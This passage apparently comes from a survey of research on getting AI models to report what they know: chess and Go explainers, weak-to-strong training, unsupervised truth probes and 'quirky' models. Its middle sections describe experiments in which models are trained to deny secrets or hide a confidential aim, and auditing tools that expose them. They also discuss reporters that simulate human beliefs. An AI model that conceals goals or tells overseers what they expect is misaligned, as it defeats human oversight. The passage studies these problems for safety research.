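To avoid this problem, Christiano proposed choosing a subject that the model had learned by doing. Developers might train one model both to play Go and to answer questions in English, then fine-tune it on questions about the game, such as whether a group of stones is alive or which of two shapes is stronger. They would leave one kind of question unlabelled, as with tone in the French experiment. The cleanest case he could think of was a program that plays the computer game StarCraft and can explain what is going on without having read anything about StarCraft.

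Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built something close to this in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their system, QUEEN, connects a small language model with little or no chess training to a version of Leela, the chess network that Fluri and colleagues had tested. Leela on its own outputs only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. At first, Bhaskar and colleagues froze both networks and trained mainly the connection between them, on questions whose answers a program could generate: which piece is on a square, what can capture what, and what the position would be after up to eight more moves.

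They then showed QUEEN about 15,000 positions with explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, a large general-purpose language model, leaving out explanations that contained errors. In each of the seven rounds of self-improvement that followed, QUEEN explained the positions that would arise after its three most promising moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, was used to screen out bad moves.

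QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same online scale. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela's contribution in an early version with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the share of puzzles in which the model's first move avoided a mistake fell from 73.9 to 9.7 percent.

The explanations improved less than the play. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to their training loop, which can't teach a model to describe patterns it has never seen described. This is roughly what we would expect if the worry about leakage is right, since the moves got much better without written examples and the descriptions apparently did not.

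They also looked at 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. In 53.8 percent of these, QUEEN recommended a different move from Leela's top move. They found this reassuring because it counts against the possibility that QUEEN copies Leela's move and makes up a reason afterwards. But a good explanation of QUEEN's choice need not describe anything Leela computed, so the result is less reassuring for anyone who wants a report of Leela's knowledge.

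QUEEN falls short of the StarCraft ideal because its first explanations came from a model trained on text about chess. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried a variant that learned instead from templates based on Stockfish's older, hand-written rules for evaluating a position. By its fourth version, the variant had reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the original. So the strong play did not depend on explanations from a model trained on chess writing, but the rules behind the templates are still chess concepts that human programmers wrote down.

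Chess may be a poor subject for this purpose. S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) remark in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* that language models have read more chess literature than most experts will in a lifetime. They compared two versions of a language model that consults a chess engine. One received a written summary of the engine's preferred moves and evaluations, and the other also received the engine's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing its output. The version with activations did better. Its advantage grew during training and persisted as the language model was scaled from 4 to 14 billion parameters. The engine therefore holds useful information that the written summary leaves out, a loss that S I and colleagues call "verbalization debt". But their tasks included predicting human players' moves and ranking puzzles by how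 interesting people found them, and a model could do well on those without reporting anything that people had missed.

Explanations are also hard to grade. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) found that words are a promising way to convey an engine's strategy to human and machine players. They also found limits to descriptions built only from named concepts, and to replacing human judges with language models, which the QUEEN evaluation did.

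No judge is needed when the rules settle a yes-or-no question. In Go, a move puts a group of stones in atari if it leaves the group one move from capture. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) made 1,000 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one stone, so that the same move creates atari on one board but not on the other. They tested LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves, after further training on Go terms and human commentary. It labelled both boards correctly in only 14.6 percent of pairs and answered atari for both in 58.1 percent.

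LoGos was trained on plenty of text about atari, but that text is unlikely to have covered the boards that Chen and colleagues had just altered. Its failure is still weak evidence of bad reporting, because Christiano's design requires a model that uses the information when it plays, and LoGos probably did not have that information. On boards where the move did not create atari, LoGos's estimates of winning chances seldom showed a clear preference between that move and a much better one. When they did, and LoGos had wrongly answered atari, the estimates favored the bad move 90.8 percent of the time, so its play was usually wrong in the same way as its report.

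### Invented facts and planted secrets

Experimenters can also make up the facts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented tastes for 100 characters, each choosing between products of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, is shopping for a condo. Each character's tastes consisted of five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much features such as ceiling height count for or against an option. They then fine-tuned two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the text, and the models could not guess them from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

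Plunkett and colleagues next asked the models to state the weights without seeing their earlier choices, and compared the answers with the weights that their choices implied. The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Before the models learned the invented tastes, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

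The models had never read these answers, and practice at reporting some of them improved their reports of others. Plunkett and colleagues do not conclude that the models introspect, since learning to choose by a weight may also create a tendency to state it. Nothing in the training rewarded a human mistake, so the experiment shows what models can report when the labels are correct.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, and another tailored its advice to the user's gender. The training conversations never stated the secret, so the models had to infer it. They learned to use it, and a smaller language model acting as an auditor could often recover it. One of the most effective techniques was to write the opening words of a confession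 and let the model finish the sentence. This form of prompting may work partly because, in many texts, people who begin to tell a secret go on to tell it.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activations. In some of the tests, the correct answers were secret words or biographical facts that experimenters had trained into the other model and that did not appear in the input text.

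The test is easier when the secret is in the model's instructions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a hidden aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep the aim confidential. The original model never admitted to the aim. Training raised a score that combines catching hidden aims with avoiding false alarms from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Further questioning recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

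Honesty about school questions thus carried over to a very different subject, and the model could not have learned the aim in pretraining. But its instructions stated the aim in plain English, so it only had to repeat them. It described the aim whether or not it had managed to carry it out.

In all these cases a human knew the planted fact first and could put it into ordinary words. A best-human simulator might still pass these tests if it treats whatever the network has learned as something an informed person would know. The training text also gives the model practice at this kind of report, since it is full of people naming words, stating preferences and admitting things.

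A model also learns planted facts late, after nearly everything else. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspection Adapters* that this timing can matter a good deal. They implanted known behaviours in hundreds of variants of a language model, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each variant describe its own behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had learned to hide their behaviours. An auditing program using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool.

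Shenoy and colleagues then varied when models learned two behaviours from sample conversations. Models reported the behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of answers when they learned them after the adapter's training, but in only 8 and 10 percent when the starting model already had them. Without an adapter, the models scored zero. Knowledge from pretraining is also in the model from the start, so success with newly planted facts may overstate how well a method would reveal it. The adapter also made many false reports, particularly on the original model, often describing behaviours from its own training examples, and nobody could have separated these from the true reports without an answer key.

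Plunkett and colleagues did one test on preferences that nobody had planted or written down. They asked their models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean deciding between two cereals, and worked out from the choices how much weight the models gave each feature. Practice at reporting planted weights raised the correlation between stated and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test comes closer to knowledge no human holds, since the experimenters had to calculate the answers from the models' behaviour. But a model that describes ordinary human tastes, and mostly chooses by them, would still get many of the weights roughly right using only what people already know.

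## Whether the human answer competes with the true one inside the model

A model that predicts its training text well has learned to predict people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. If people then label its training examples, training may produce a human simulator more easily than a direct translator.

Burns and colleagues used the term "imitation saliency" for how easily a model can reproduce its supervisor's judgements, including the errors. They listed this and pretraining leakage as the two main differences between their weak-to-strong experiments and the case they care about. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, but nothing in pretraining had specifically taught the student models to predict a small language model. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in these tests than with human labelers.

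A rough calculation shows why the source of the errors matters. Suppose labelers mark 1,000 examples and get 100 wrong. A model that uses the true answers needs extra information to account for the wrong labels. If it treats every label as having a 10 percent chance of being wrong, it needs about 0.47 bits per label, or 469 bits in all, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A model that predicts the labelers perfectly doesn't need those 469 bits, but it has to specify how the labelers judge. If that takes over 469 bits more than specifying the truth, the truth is still the shorter explanation of the labels. But a model that already contains a good predictor of people might need only a few extra bits to use it.

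The comparison suggests what to expect from training, although training a network is not literally a search for the shortest explanation. Random errors should do little harm, because no rule predicts them. More labels should favor imitation, since with 10,000 labels and the same error rate the saving rises to 4,690 bits, while the description of the labelers stays the same length. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that works with openly available models, interpret weak-to-strong training similarly. In their view, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger bias towards the truth.

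### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues measured imitation directly by counting how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. After ordinary training, students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they had picked up some of the supervisor's errors.

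Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity and the training rewarded them for matching the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested that large pretrained models may be poor at fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when they have limited data to learn from. But larger students did not always recover more of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same.

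Adding a confidence loss to training also reduced copying. This extra term rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. This roughly matches the original results, in which the large improvements came with much bigger students.

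Students outperform their supervisors by disagreeing with them where the supervisors are wrong. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents a theory in which the student gains more the more it disagrees with its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60 percent accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70 percent and reach 75 percent, because each has knowledge the other lacks.

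These explanations make it risky to assume that the trend with size also holds for human labelers. A larger student may have less in common with a small supervisor, which would help it avoid the supervisor's errors. But a larger student also tends to predict people better, so with human labels, greater size could make the labelers' errors easier to copy.

### Equal error rates, unequal damage

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of predictable errors on SciQ, a set of science questions. They took a mid-sized model's internal representation of each question and built supervisors that could use only the first part of it. The students used all of it, so they could in principle reproduce any of these supervisors exactly. The students ended up barely more accurate than the supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors'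 labels. Students trained on this set were much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student filtered out the noise and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

They found similar differences on other language tasks. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate, putting the errors on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where a strong model was least confident. Students' results varied widely between these sets. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors.

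In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made copying effortless by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question before asking the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. Human labelers would not normally write their verdicts into the question, so a model would have to predict them. The experiment shows how little of the gain may survive if a model can predict them almost perfectly.

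Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a labeler will be. Li and Cai (2026) proved this for a class of simple linear students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A labeler's usefulness depends on how much of its error remains after the student has learned from it, which can differ greatly between labelers with similar errors. Unlabeled examples do not contain enough information to measure this remaining error. A limited number of correct labels can provide the missing information, but no such labels exist for questions that nobody can grade.

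Errors can also match mistakes that the model already makes. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a method for vision-language models to improve themselves, distinguishes errors that are independent of the input from errors concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong. A model can tolerate many errors of the first kind, but further training on the second kind reinforces its failures. Human labels could likewise reinforce misconceptions that a model learned from its training text, if the labelers share them.

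Some systematic errors are less harmful. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that rely on misleading cues. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most of camels show deserts, so a weak model may judge partly by the background and do badly on the minority of unusual photographs. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that a student with enough labels always beats such a supervisor if unusual cases are equally common in the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels. If the two proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear however many labels there are. In experiments on image datasets, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results. People who learned to judge from ordinary cases and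 then had to label strange ones would be in the less favorable situation, where the proportions differ.

At least some human errors are regular enough for a model to learn as rules. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained language models on invented examples of faulty reasoning, checking that each wrong answer fitted a particular misconception. The models became better at predicting what a student with a given misconception would answer, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. But experts may err less regularly on problems beyond them than schoolchildren do in mathematics. Burns and colleagues said that the structure of human errors still needed study. As one check, they proposed having third-graders supervise their strongest models.

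If a supervisor's errors are predictable, a training method might also correct for them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, using information such as the supervisor's confidence, and combines this estimate with the strong model's initial prediction. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on judging chat replies. The agents' best method reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand.

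The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a program that scored them against the correct answers, so an answer key guided their choice of methods. The supervisor was also a model, with half a billion parameters. When the researchers tried the error-correcting method on a production model, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method has a further problem with human labelers, because it uses the strong model's initial answers to identify wrong labels. If those answers are themselves predictions of what people would say, the method will tend to confirm human errors.

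### Looking for truth without labels

A student model that has learned to copy errors may still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels. On several language tasks, the probes averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original model and 78 percent after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal representations, but training the probes still required correct labels.

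Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". CCS records the model's activations on both versions. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.

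The probe turns the two sets of activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one. Without the second term, a probe that gave 0.5 for everything would have no loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

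Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS cannot determine which of its two answers means "true", so the researchers scored it using whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions. They described a way to choose the assignment without labels but did not use it in the main results.

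They also put wrongly answered questions before each test question to see whether they would mislead the models. Most models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS scored 83.8 percent on the same model with the misleading examples and 82.1 percent without them. So the probe can find something other than what the model is about to output. But people could answer all of these questions, so a probe that found what people believe would have done just as well. Collin Burns, first author on both this work and the weak-to-strong experiments, suspected that language models of the time might represent little more than what a human would call true.

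### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The loss does not favor truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss with any division of the questions into two groups. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other. A probe that sets p⁺ to h and p⁻ to 1 − h gives probabilities that add up to one and are always confident, so both terms of the loss are zero. The division could match the true answers, the answers a human would give, or nothing meaningful.

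The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. In many runs, CCS sorted the reviews by the added word, and its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Two standard methods that look for the main groupings in the activations did the same.

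For a more realistic distraction, Farquhar and colleagues added the randomly chosen opinion of a character named Alice and said that everyone always copied her answers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This experiment has the same limitation as the one in which Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into the question, because the model did not have to work out what Alice thought. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the answer at the end, without representing her opinion.

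In another experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt showed her correctly identifying the topics of short texts except when the topic was a company, and explained that she got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic.

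These results suggest that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem as a hidden assumption in CCS that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS gave mostly the same answers as a method that ignores consistency, so the consistency requirement may have contributed little to CCS's success.

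CCS can still be useful when combined with labels. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents discovered used the weak supervisor's labels to decide which of the probe's answers meant "true", then gave more weight to training examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed. With a further stage of training for consistency, this method achieved a PGR of 0.93. But if the labelers were human and the probe had found what people believe, agreement between them would be weaker evidence that a label was correct.

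### Choosing between the candidates

Collin Burns foresaw this difficulty in 2022 and proposed a way around it. He expected a superhuman language model to represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what a human would say and what the model itself believes. A researcher could find one with a method like CCS, then keep searching for different ones until there were no more, which would leave a short list to choose from.

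To choose between the two features, Burns suggested using questions that are too hard for people, assuming that the model represents the answers at all. A human would not know the answers, so the feature for what a human would say should be close to 50/50 between true and false, while the feature for what the model believes should strongly favor one or the other. The proposal is attractive where no answer key exists, because the researcher would not need to know the answers.

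But people are often confident and wrong. Someone who sees the diamond on the SmartVault's camera will say that it is safe, even if the camera is pointed at a photograph. Most people given the puzzle about the rolling circle will answer three without much hesitation. On such questions the human feature would show as much confidence as the model's belief, and the test could not distinguish them. When a reader raised this objection, Burns answered that researchers could first identify the right feature using questions on which people clearly have no opinion, and then apply it to the question about the diamond.

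This answers the objection for the ordinary human feature, but it doesn't show that the confident feature is the truth, because other features could be confident where most people have no opinion. A believer in astrology may have a firm view about which of two strangers will have a better year. Hubinger's reporter, with its imaginary extra cameras, would also be confident about things the owner could not see, and could still be wrong. Burns considered a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. He suggested that such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from an honest AI's.

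The proposal also depends on the list being short. Burns imagined that choosing from it would take one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people believe. One reader gave an extreme example in which a model stores each fact along its own direction. Every possible way of labelling those facts true or false would then be a consistent feature, so 100 facts would give 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Real models probably don't store facts so separately, but the example shows that consistency alone puts no useful limit on the number of candidates.

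Experimenters could test part of the proposal by selecting a feature using questions on which the labelers have no opinion, then grading it on questions that the labelers confidently get wrong but whose answers the experimenters know. Failure would be serious evidence against the method. Success would show that the feature does not represent the labelers' beliefs, though it might still represent the beliefs of better-informed people.

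### A model with two characters

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models in which they knew exactly what the rival answer was. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when the name Alice appeared in the question and followed a faulty rule when the name was Bob.

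| Question | Rule for Bob's answers |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if it is east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Is this person the author of this book? | Yes if the first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activations for questions about Alice and tested them on questions about Bob. Their version of PGR compares each probe with two others, one trained on Bob's answers, which sets the floor, and one trained on correct answers, which sets the ceiling. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one.

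The best probing method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The models' activations still contained much of the truth when training had taught the models to output something else. Probes on middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's false answers.

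CCS recovered 54 percent in the harder test. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, it recovered only 15 percent, even though they used correct labels to decide which of its answers meant "true". The main advantage of an unsupervised method is supposed to be that it can learn from questions nobody can label, but here the additional questions made CCS worse. Another technique, which looked for unusual patterns in the activations without trying to recover the right answer, did better. Its best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

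Mallen and colleagues describe Bob's errors as "somewhat plausible mistakes", and some are. People do assume that a region's largest city is its capital. For questions about whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob looks for words such as "not" and "never", a shortcut based on patterns that other researchers had found in human-written examples. But people do not normally accept a sum as correct because its first digit is one too high. All of Bob's rules are also much simpler than human judgement. The models learned to apply them to Bob only in a short final stage of training, whereas a language model learns to predict people throughout its pretraining.

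A larger difference is in what the probe's training labels can rule out. Bob's rules often give wrong answers even to easy questions, so a probe for "what Bob would say" would fit the labels on Alice's questions poorly. Human labelers answer the easy questions correctly, so training on those questions would not favor a probe for the truth over a probe for what a human would say. In the quirky models, the main alternative to the truth that fits the training labels is "what the model is about to output", since Alice's answers are true and the model outputs them. The experiment is good evidence that probes can avoid learning that alternative, but weaker evidence about a model whose representation of human opinion agrees with the truth on every question the labelers can check.

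In a closer test, Bob would answer all the easy questions correctly and make humanlike errors on the hard ones. The test would also use a model that could predict those errors before the experiment began. Researchers could measure that ability by asking the model how a group of real people would answer questions they get wrong. They could then see whether training on those people's labels works less well for models that predict their answers better.

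## Whether a model represents truths that humans have no words for

The quirky models answered questions about capitals, authors and sums. The people who wrote those questions had words for everything in them and knew what a right answer would look like, as experimenters with an answer key nearly always do. But a model's knowledge may rest on concepts that people lack. A method that works on questions about capitals might fail on such knowledge, even if the model had never read the answers and had no tendency to imitate people.

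People can be ignorant of a fact even when they have all the concepts needed to understand it. The diamond's owner may not know whether it is still in the vault, but would understand the answer immediately. In other cases, people understand the question but have no way to work out the answer. A biologist would understand a protein shape predicted by the imagined successor to AlphaFold, even if nobody could explain how the system arrived at it.

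Sometimes people lack the concepts to state a fact. Nobody in 1700 could have asked whether a virus causes smallpox. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. People would have no word for such a principle, so they could not ask whether it applied to the next election. A gradeable test of this kind is hard to build because the experimenter would normally need the concept to write the answer key.

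### A predictor with no variable for diamonds

A model may also lack a concept that people have, which can make ordinary questions harder. For example, an AI might predict camera footage perfectly even though nothing in its computation corresponds neatly to "diamond". Researchers call this problem an ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world.

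Christiano and colleagues considered giving people the concepts the predictor uses to describe the world. In a speculative scheme called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. Ideally, the change would add something like the physics of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains neither concept. Someone who adopted it could say what the camera would show but could not label the footage "diamond safe" or "diamond stolen".

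Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code for our own universe from aliens who are simulating it. People could run the code and watch themselves walking around on a screen. Within a few years, they might find which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects, even if discovering the code unaided would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure for confirming a correspondence in any ontology, and did not have one. Without it, developers would have to go back to training a reporter on labelled examples, which could again produce a human simulator.

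The easiest mismatch to picture is one in physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI represents atoms. Christiano and colleagues did not think this very likely. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's representations are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and may not have short explanations. In 2021 they could recognize some of the computations inside large language models but not many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts, but also that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. They could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50 percent of the remaining problem or 5 percent.

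*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how a mismatch between an AI's world model and a person's could make it simpler for the AI to copy what the person would conclude than to answer honestly. If an AI has no concept of a tree, the simplest way to translate its knowledge into human terms may be to generate the video a camera would record, then infer what in a person's picture of the world would explain that video. This gives the right answer for most trees but a wrong one when the video misleads, as with the photograph taped over the SmartVault's lens.

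Experiments on current language models could easily miss this failure. These models learned from human text, so they probably already have something close to the concept of a tree, which a reporter can use directly.

### Burns's case for a truth that methods can find

In 2022 Collin Burns argued that future language models would represent whether statements are true even when no human knows. He imagined a much more capable successor to GPT-3 that could, for instance, predict future news articles. His argument has four steps:

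1. Suppose a prompt contained several questions that the model can answer and no human can, each followed by its true answer. Given another question like them, the model would continue with a true answer.
2. To do that, the model would have to represent whether a statement is true, because this helps it predict the text.
3. Networks often represent useful features in a simple form, such as a single direction in their activations. Today's models seem to represent the truth of ordinary statements in this way, and later models would probably do the same for statements beyond human knowledge.
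4. A method that uses no human labels, such as contrast-consistent search, does not depend on whether people know the answers. If it finds truth in today's models, it could also find it in later ones.

Nobody could write the prompt in the first step, since nobody has the answers. Burns used it only to describe what a good enough predictor would do. If every answer so far has been correct, the most likely continuation is another correct answer. Christiano accepted this step.

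The second step is less secure. Burns compared truth with sentiment, which a model represents because the mood of a review helps it predict the next sentence. But nearly all the text a model learns from was written by people, who did not know these answers either. One reader suggested that the model might represent only what the most reliable authors would say. Burns thought this was probably right by default in many settings, but he expected truth to add something in others, including the imagined prompt. He suggested a prompt that would make the model give some weight to the possibility that a truthful, superhuman author had written the text. He thought it would be much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to say so.

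A model could also answer correctly without representing truth as a single feature. It might use one set of computations for questions about proteins and another for questions about elections, and the two might share nothing that a probe could find. Christiano agreed with the second step only for a suitable meaning of "represent".

Burns said that his experiments had not tested the third step for questions beyond human knowledge. He also worried that a model might have superhuman beliefs without connecting them to language. His example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and other games at a superhuman level but has no words for what it has learned. This was also Christiano's biggest concern, especially for a future model whose beliefs were no longer tied to things people say. He wanted to see the methods tried on Go programs that had never been trained on true sentences.

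Christiano's main reply was that the outcome depends on how simple it is to extract the truth. He said a reporter might learn either to "report the truth" or to "minimize loss", which means using all the information it has to give whichever answer scores best. When people supply the labels, that is the answer people would give. If a single direction in the activations represents truth, the reporter only has to read it, which is far simpler than predicting people's answers. If the reporter has to assemble the truth from unfamiliar concepts through a long calculation, predicting people's answers may be simpler. Burns's argument did not persuade Christiano that a single direction would still represent truth once models understood things that people do not.

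This reply also weakens the fourth step. Christiano pointed out that methods without labels mostly work when truth has a simple representation, and that ordinary training with a complexity penalty needs much the same condition. Removing human labels eliminates one difference between questions humans can grade and questions they can't, but the truth could still be easy to read from the model on gradeable questions and hard to read on ungradeable ones.

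Burns and Christiano gave fairly similar odds. Burns gave his hypothesis about 75 to 80 percent, mostly because it allowed for researchers easily adjusting the model's prompt or training if the model did not represent truth by default. Christiano put the chance at better than even, at least for some time after models pass human level, and Burns guessed that he meant about 60 percent. Both estimates were forecasts, since neither man had results from a model with knowledge its experimenters lacked.

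### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can study such knowledge in AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had nevertheless developed many representations that correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have.

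The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero's games involve concepts missing from human games. They ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent dimensions the activations covered for each group. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. Greater variety on the board does not explain this difference, because the raw positions covered 730 dimensions for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's.

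To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used the search that AlphaZero performs before each move, in which it explores many possible continuations and picks the best. They compared the continuation it chose with inferior ones it had rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and that a plan based on the concept increases it. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected continuations, the method finds the v that

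minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favors directions that involve few neurons. The constraint requires every position in the chosen continuation to score at least as high on the concept as its counterpart in the rejected one. The inequality is reversed for plans meant to prevent something. The calculation uses no human labels.

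Schut and colleagues chose starting positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They filtered the directions they found in two stages. The first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second stage tested novelty, measured by whether combinations of patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction more accurately than combinations from human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

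The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four chess puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

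| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
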